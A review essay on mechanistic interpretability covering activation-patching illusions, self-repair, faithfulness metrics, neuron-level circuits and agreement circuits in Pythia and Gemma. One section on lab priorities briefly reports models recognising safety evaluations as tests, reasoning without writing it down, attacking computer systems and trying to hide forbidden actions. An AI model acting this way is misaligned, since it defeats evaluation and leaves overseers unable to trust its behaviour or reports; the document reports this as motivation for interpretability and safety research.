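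They repeated the test on facts in GPT-2 XL. For pairs such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they trained a direction in the MLP neurons to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The directions had strong effects, but these disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. Patching all the block's neurons from one prompt to the other barely changed the difference between the two answers' logits.

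Like a patch along one direction, a ROME edit adds a fixed vector to the block's output in proportion to the neuron activations along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues found interventions on activations that closely imitated ROME edits across many middle layers. Without the disconnected part, each intervention scored below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore create a route through a block that had no role in recalling the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact in layers where tracing doesn't locate it.

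### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a correct explanation can involve such directions too.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by the weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. The third activation carries the signal. If x is 1 and a patch replaces the third activation with its value for an input of 5, the output becomes 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third activation's direction that the output weights ignore and patched along the rest, the output was only 1.8. By the test that Makelov and colleagues used, the correct direction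 would look illusory.

The output drops to 1.8 because Wu and colleagues did not scale the remaining vector back to length 1. With that correction, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction, which combines the first two activations, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without the correction. Makelov and colleagues had already said that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its coordinates swaps the directions' roles. Their argument relies more on the real models, where such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP block with the residual stream.

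Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from those models. The patch in the MLP block changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several heads often contribute to one signal, so a single part can matter even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

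The choice of measure affects the reply's own results. Wu and colleagues trained DAS on single heads in layer 8, and none could change the answer. Even the layer's two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, together reached an interchange accuracy below 20%. They conclude that the information about position is spread over many heads. But interchange accuracy counts only changed answers, so a head that carries a third of the signal would also score zero.

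For facts, they object that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of prompts. Such a direction may represent nothing more general than "return the source's answer". They recommend training on many facts and testing on others. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of DAS.

Comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole vector is a useful check, but a direction with the larger effect may still be partly genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole vector. The MLP case is more suspicious because patching the whole vector did not shift the output in the intended way.

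### Self-repair after ablation

Dormant routes can make an irrelevant part look important. Ablation has the opposite problem when later parts of the model compensate for the damage.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the direct and total effects of each layer on 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top answer's logit, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers may also depend on the replaced output.

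Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads, but it isn't necessary for this effect, which appears in Chinchilla, a model trained without dropout.

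Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect. Self-repair occurred for many late heads, but the percentage varied across heads and even across tokens for one head. Sometimes the logit rose after an ablation, so the model did better without the head.

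Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation of a head in the last layer, with no later head or MLP block to respond, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

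Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is missing, but different neurons did this on different prompts.

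A small drop after ablation therefore doesn't show that a part is unimportant in the intact model. Searches for circuits can still work, because a few parts matter far more than the rest and usually stand out even after partial repair. Parts near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's length most, or holding the normalisation factor fixed. Fixing the factor removes one source of repair, but the heads and neurons can still compensate.

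### How much a faithfulness score depends on the test

To score a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, and they have to choose how. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then retested the IOI circuit, changing parts of the procedure:

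| Procedure | Logit difference kept by the IOI circuit |
| --- | --- |
| Published test: mean-ablate heads, at specific token positions | 87% |
| Ablate connections instead of heads | median well above 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of a mean | lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |
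| Use more prompts to calculate the mean activation | higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. The score above 100% is especially awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections most closely matches their claim.

Because prompts differ, averaging the logit differences before calculating a percentage can give a different score from averaging each prompt's percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real IOI prompts, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The published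 average therefore doesn't show that the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

Miller and colleagues found a similar problem with the circuit that Nanda and colleagues had used to study how Pythia-2.8b recalls athletes' sports. The circuit did far worse when the activations of the ablated parts were replaced with those from an athlete in another sport than when they were replaced with an average. With the other athlete's activations, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing among three sports, because the ablated parts were supplying evidence for a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original study, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to find where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit.

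Grammar circuits can also produce logit differences far from the full model's. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose structure is temporarily ambiguous. For one type of sentence, a circuit in Pythia-70m had 348% of the full model's logit difference. For another type, a circuit in Google's Gemma had only 7% of the full model's.

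Some of these differences arise because researchers are asking different questions. Under zero ablation, for example, the IOI circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers specify the ablation and the measure. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose replacing a part's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance. This makes the choice of replacement less arbitrary, but the method still addresses only one of these questions.

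A circuit can also score well because the parts ablated outside it cancel each other out. A comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suggests ablating random or deliberately chosen subsets of these parts instead of always ablating them all. If two important parts cancel, ablating only one would reveal their importance.

### Testing published circuits against chance

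Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests with explicit thresholds. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
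- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

Researchers applied these tests to six circuits. Two were in tiny transformers compiled from a program, so the circuits were known in advance. The other four were published circuits in trained models, including one that completes documentation for Python functions (docstrings).

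| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits came from toy transformers, while the two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small. None of the six circuits handled grammatical agreement or factual recall.

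A circuit that scored below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, however small the gap. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real departure.

Failing the minimality test is more informative because it shows that a circuit contains connections it doesn't need. Removing about half the connections from the Greater-Than circuit, or about 20% from the IOI circuit, changed faithfulness little.

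All four published circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random set of the same number of connections from outside it. But for IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so the damage from removing a circuit also depends on the method.

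The tests support different claims:

| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | The circuit reproduces the average behaviour under one kind of ablation | Other ablations, single prompts, and what each part does |
| Causal scrubbing | The network doesn't need the information that the explanation omits | Whether the explanation is too broad or too detailed |
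| Interchange interventions | Changing a proposed variable has the predicted effect | Untested variables and inputs |
| DAS | Some learned direction can control the output as predicted | Whether the model normally uses that direction |
| Ablation of one part | The rest of the model can't fully replace the part | How much the part contributes when nothing is missing |
| Independence | No detectable trace of the task remains outside the circuit | Traces too weak for the test to detect |
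| Minimality | No connection in the circuit is clearly unnecessary | Whether the circuit lacks something |

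## The return to individual neurons and the change in research aims, 2025 to 2026

Researchers built SAEs and transcoders because most believed that a model's own neurons were too tangled to serve as the parts of a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenged that belief. Using subject-verb agreement as the main test, Arora, Wu and colleagues, most of them at the research lab Transluce, found that neurons can form circuits as small and as faithful as those made of SAE features. This result depended on where they measured the neurons and how they scored them.

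### Inside the MLP block

An MLP block in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations at each token and multiplies them by a matrix to produce an output vector with 4,096 entries. Earlier comparisons with SAE features had treated the entries of the output vector as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller on the four agreement structures from Marks and colleagues.

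Suppose one neuron responds to plural subjects. In a circuit made of neuron activations, it is one node. But the neuron adds a vector to the block's output, and nearly all of that vector's 4,096 entries may be nonzero. A circuit made of output entries would then need many more nodes to carry the same signal.

The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, so each activation is a distinct unit in the model's computation. The entries of the output vector are not distinct in this way, because later layers read the vector through matrices, and a researcher could rotate it, adjust those matrices to match and get the same predictions. Arora and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the activations work better.

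### Scoring neurons with RelP

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP, a method that they and another group developed at the same time. RelP runs the model normally on a prompt, then freezes the parts of the computation that make it nonlinear:

- **Normalisation:** the number that divides the vector stays fixed.
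- **Attention:** the attention weights stay fixed.
- **SiLU**, the nonlinear function in Llama's neurons: SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) is between 0 and 1, and σ(x) stays fixed.

One backward pass through this frozen version gives a slope for every neuron. The score is then

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the other prompt) × slope in the frozen version

The freezing helps with flat slopes, which had caused attribution patching to miss important connections. At x = −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28, but its curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of that output to x. RelP fixes σ(x) at 0.22 and uses that as the slope. Multiplying 0.22 by −1.28 gives −0.28, SiLU's output.

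Llama's neurons also multiply two terms that both depend on the input. If the terms are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each term by its slope gives each a credit of 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves the slopes so that the credit adds up to 12.

Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each structure and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, in the original model without any freezing. About 200 neurons, out of nearly 460,000 at each token, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is complete if ablating it removes the model's preference for the right verb. RelP needed one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. RelP also did best among the attribution methods they ran on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

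The connections between the neurons are much less compact. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%, which is too many to read in a diagram.

The circuits also consist only of MLP neurons, while the attention heads keep running. Because RelP freezes attention weights, it does not count a neuron's effect on where a head attends, a limitation it shares with attribution graphs.

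### Dallas again, with neurons

Arora and colleagues then returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered it. Arora and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and wrote 50 questions of the same kind.

On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another system had generated automatically, and sorted these neurons by hand into six groups. The groups matched the earlier ones: the idea of a capital, the idea of a state, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Some of the labels fit loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

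The researchers tested the groups by multiplying each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except the one for states changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of the 50 questions, rescaling this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model therefore already represented the state, and converting it to the capital depended partly on this neuron. Merullo and colleagues found a similar step in GPT-2 medium, where an MLP block turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" at the end of the prompt.

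The steering results are good evidence that the 23 neurons do roughly what their labels describe. They provide little evidence about the other 234, which the researchers left out of the diagram. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated system to group and describe them.

### Was superposition a misreading?

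In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the evidence that had convinced him and the rest of the field.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons and be stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

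He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If the network were using superposition, making it smaller should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

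Cammarata proposes that most neurons in language models with several apparent jobs started with one job and grew into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its two jobs were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, his team treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, with 2% to 4% not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

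The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Once we see that a neuron responds to two topics, we can easily find a link between them, so the evidence he collected by watching neurons develop during training is stronger. The retrained image model is also better evidence about image models than about language models.

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions that MIT Technology Review collected from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who helped develop causal abstraction, considers the essay hardly more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes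 the overall picture much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Measurements from one model, then from 23

Three weeks after that article, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The companion studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts.

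At every token, the researchers set the most weakly activated 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. The neurons set to zero can differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons altogether.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons drove it and which ones used its output. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally serves a separate function related to tornadoes.

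The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then gave the descriptions to another model. Using only a neuron's description, that model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text is seldom about a specific topic such as Colorado. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test of the description.

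In a more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage they judged recoverable, but only for strong activations. Strong activations also affect the model most, so a description can be useful even if it omits much of what a neuron responds to weakly.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether the sparsity holds in other models. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measured the minimum number of neurons per token needed to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%.

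The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
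| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the original result also depends on which neurons the researchers counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not include it. When inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

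These counts are much higher than the 200 neurons in the agreement circuits. They cover all the active neurons a model needs to predict any possible next token, while an agreement circuit only has to account for the choice between two forms of one verb.

The follow-up doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, because it measured how many neurons a model needs, not whether their functions are easy to describe. Its researchers plan a separate labelling study to test it.

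Even if the estimate holds up, superposition could still be present outside the neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron responding to unrelated things is only one possible sign of superposition. Suppose each of the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's MLP blocks stood for a separate concept. They would all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, which is too few to give every concept its own perpendicular direction. The MLP blocks would be easier to interpret, but attention heads would still have to read from a vector in which concepts overlap.

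### Training a model to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training. They trained small transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, so training is less likely to spread a computation across thousands of neurons.

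The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they mean-ablated everything else. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This is a little like agreement, since an earlier token determines the form of a later one and other text comes in between. The circuit needs only two MLP neurons and one attention head:

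1. One neuron detects any quotation mark. The other distinguishes double marks from single ones.
2. At the end of the string, the head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
3. The copied signal raises the logit of the matching mark.

This account explains why the head attends where it does, which an attribution graph does not. In another task, the model had to close a list with either one or two brackets. The circuit averages over the earlier text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that extra text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did.

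The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. None of the 20 tasks involved English grammar or recalling facts about the world. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the concern that a search for the smallest working circuit could find one that is easy to read but doesn't work the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, but those results are preliminary.

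### Two laboratories change their aims

Meanwhile, two of the largest interpretability teams dropped full reverse-engineering as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its eight authors include Conmy, McDougall, Chughtai, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, all of whom had worked on reverse-engineering circuits or factual recall.

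They now aim to work directly on problems they think must be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well. They choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for later safety problems. They urge other researchers who share their goals to do the same, even when the work no longer involves a model's mechanisms.

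Nanda explained some of the reasons the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One influential example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised safety evaluations as tests, which made its good behaviour hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition by adding simple vectors to the model's activations, without needing a circuit. Earlier in 2025, the DeepMind team had also found that SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts.

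Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main long-term project had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

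Lindsey argues that safety work needs interpretability now. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team therefore works on monitoring activations directly and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

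Both teams' argument is about what to do first when models are improving quickly and the older project of full reverse-engineering has no clear end date. Neither team claims to have shown that the project is impossible.

A critique called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this way of measuring progress will crowd out understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but the new approach compares the results with those of methods that never look inside. Only projects that beat those methods will survive, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critique's example is a technique that translates activations into sentences. It may produce a sentence about a thought the model never had, and researchers can't trace the sentence back to a specific part of the activation.

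Supporters of the older aim also compare it to debugging. A programmer who sees only a program's output may get rid of an error without knowing whether it will return on other inputs. Someone who has traced the cause can predict this better, as Gao and colleagues did with the brackets. But the clearest examples so far come from small models or narrow tasks, and the DeepMind team objects that this may not change soon enough to help.

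Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models produce their outputs and how training generalises. It now works at several levels of abstraction, so an explanation no longer has to be in terms of individual components.

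## Grammar circuits traced from subject to verb, 2024 to 2026

As of 2021, nobody had traced subject-verb agreement through a transformer from the subject to the verb. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced most of this path in Google's Gemma 2B. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues traced it through individual neurons in Pythia-1b and found a circuit of eighteen MLP neurons and one attention head.

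### From a plural noun to a plural verb

Yao and colleagues searched for the circuit with sentences such as "The guard near the doctors", in which either noun can be singular or plural. They ranked neurons with RelP and added a few that write along directions DAS had found. Then they removed three of the 21 candidates because losing them made little difference. The remaining circuit works in three steps, with layers counted from zero:

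1. At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns.
2. At the last word before the verb, head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) brings in the subject's number.
3. At the same word, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs.

The researchers tested the ten subject neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 words that aren't nouns. One neuron in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on the other words. The other nine show the same pattern, so this part of the circuit represents a singular subject only by the absence of a plural signal. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied had separate units for singular and plural.

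The output of L13 H7 has 256 dimensions before its final matrix, but nearly all of its effect on agreement comes from one direction, found with DAS. Swapping only that direction between a singular and a plural sentence moved the model 71% of the way to the other sentence's answer. Swapping the other 255 dimensions moved it 3% the wrong way. DAS can find directions that affect the answer only through a normally inactive pathway, but this is less of a concern here because swapping the head's whole output, which involves no learned direction, moved the model 68% of the way.

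Three of the eight final neurons promote the right verb. One is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while the other two are active after singular subjects. The remaining five promote the wrong verb, and ablating all five increased the model's preference for the right verb by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them in the circuit because they wanted it to represent what the model does, even if that lowered the circuit's score. The IOI circuit includes negative heads for the same reason.

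### What the scores measure

Both scores come from the agreement gap, which is the average logit difference between the original sentence's verb and the other form. It was +3.48 for the untouched sentences and −3.48 after the researchers changed the subject's number. Mean ablation of the circuit reduced the gap to +0.76, and patching in its activations from the other sentence changed it to −2.29. Therefore

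necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

The model normally gives the right verb odds of about 32 to 1 over the wrong one. Without the circuit's signal, the odds fall to 2 to 1. With the signal from the other sentence, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong verb.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on L13 H7 together with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 115,000 neurons. The scores rose only to 83% and 88%. They also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of the remaining neurons with those from random sentences. The gap was +3.68 when the random sentence had a subject of the same number and +3.54 when it didn't, so the neurons outside the circuit carry little information about number.

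Yao and colleagues state that this is only part of the agreement mechanism. A second head, L15 H2, carries number to the last word. L13 H7 reads number from the preposition as well as the subject, and the route through the preposition has about half as much effect. Only attention could have moved the subject's number to the preposition, but the circuit doesn't include the head that did this.

The researchers also excluded the MLP block in layer 0 from the circuit because ablating it at the subject did so much damage, whereas ablating the whole MLP block in layer 5 barely affected the model's loss. They suggest that layer 0 creates the number signal and that the ten neurons amplify it. If so, the circuit starts after the model has encoded the noun as plural.

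### Other sentences, and one that fails

Yao and colleagues then tested the same neurons and head on sentences they had not used in the search. The last row of the table covers 80 examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Between subject and verb | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, guard as its subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
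| Relative clause, guard as its object | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Natural text | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85%). Its activations were interchangeable between structures. When the researchers inserted activations from a sentence with a relative clause into one with a prepositional phrase, sufficiency was at least 95%. This is better evidence of a shared signal than finding the same neurons active in both structures, because it shows that later neurons could use the activations from the other structure. Activations from the short sentences transferred less well to the longer ones, with sufficiency between 53% and 59%.

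The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model itself had no trouble with these sentences, and its gap was +3.70 for one number and −3.87 for the other. But swapping the circuit's activations only reduced the gap from +3.70 to +0.56:

(3.70 − 0.56) / (3.70 + 3.87) = 42%

Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons in layers 14 and 15 work only when the prediction comes right after a noun phrase. The phrase doesn't have to end in a noun, since the circuit works after "The guard that the doctor liked". After an adverb, the model presumably uses other neurons to choose the verb, but the researchers have not looked for them.

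### The circuit changes after the model has learned agreement

Pythia's developers released copies of each model from many points in training, so Yao and colleagues could repeat their measurements on earlier versions. At steps 256 and 512 of 143,000, Pythia-1b always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000, it got both sentences right in 99.0% of pairs. At the end of training, it did so in 94.8%, and the errors were in sentences with an attractor.

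The circuit changed a great deal after step 2,000, although behaviour changed little. The second column of the table gives the estimated number of top-ranked subject neurons at which both necessity and sufficiency reach 50%. The other columns give the lower of the two scores for each head.

| Training step | Subject neurons | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less |
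| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons at the subject's position fell steeply and then rose a little. Neurons elsewhere in the sentence could have taken over, but another test pooled 1,024 neurons from the subject, preposition and last word, and compared the top 16 with the whole pool. The top 16 supplied 12% of what the pool added to the heads' necessity at step 2,000, and 52% by the end of training.

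Many neurons stayed important while the leading attention head changed. Path patching showed that subject neurons that had acted mainly through L15 H7 later acted mainly through L13 H7. The neurons need not have changed much, since any head in a later layer can read what they add at the subject.

The researchers repeated the study on ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, each with a different random seed. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and the top three heads changed in all of them. The ten runs ended with ten different leading heads, all in the last third of the network. A result about one head may therefore not hold even for another run of the same model.

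In eight of these runs, the number of subject neurons fell from several hundred to between 6 and 58. The other two had sudden setbacks in training. In one of them, the count jumped from 35 to 255, and only one of the original 35 neurons was in the new set. The model also lost a good part of its ability to handle agreement and had to relearn it. Yao and colleagues don't know why circuits usually shrink. They guess that the first, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

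Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already seen parts of a circuit change while behaviour stayed the same (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks throughout the training of several Pythia models. In Pythia-160m, one head began acting as a name mover for the IOI task after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. The steps of the IOI algorithm stayed the same. The researchers measured how much each type of head depended on the one before it, and these scores did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed.

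That result may not extend to agreement, because Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm stayed stable only on IOI. For agreement, they measured circuit size and how much the components overlapped over time. The Pythia-1b results suggest that the agreement algorithm keeps its outline but gains a step. L15 H7 is in the last layer, so no later layer can process its output, whereas L13 H7 is followed by two layers whose neurons can turn its signal into a choice of verb. The highest RelP score of any neuron at the last word also rose from about 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training, while the highest score at the subject rose less, from 0.05 to 0.40.

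### One number signal for English and Spanish

In Gemma 2B, the main head for agreement is also head 7 in layer 13, but this is a coincidence because head numbers have no meaning across models. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this head by patching activations on English sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. They then found that one neuron in the same layer's MLP block accounts for much of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Neurons in Gemma can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, and this one promotes plural verbs when positive and singular verbs when negative.

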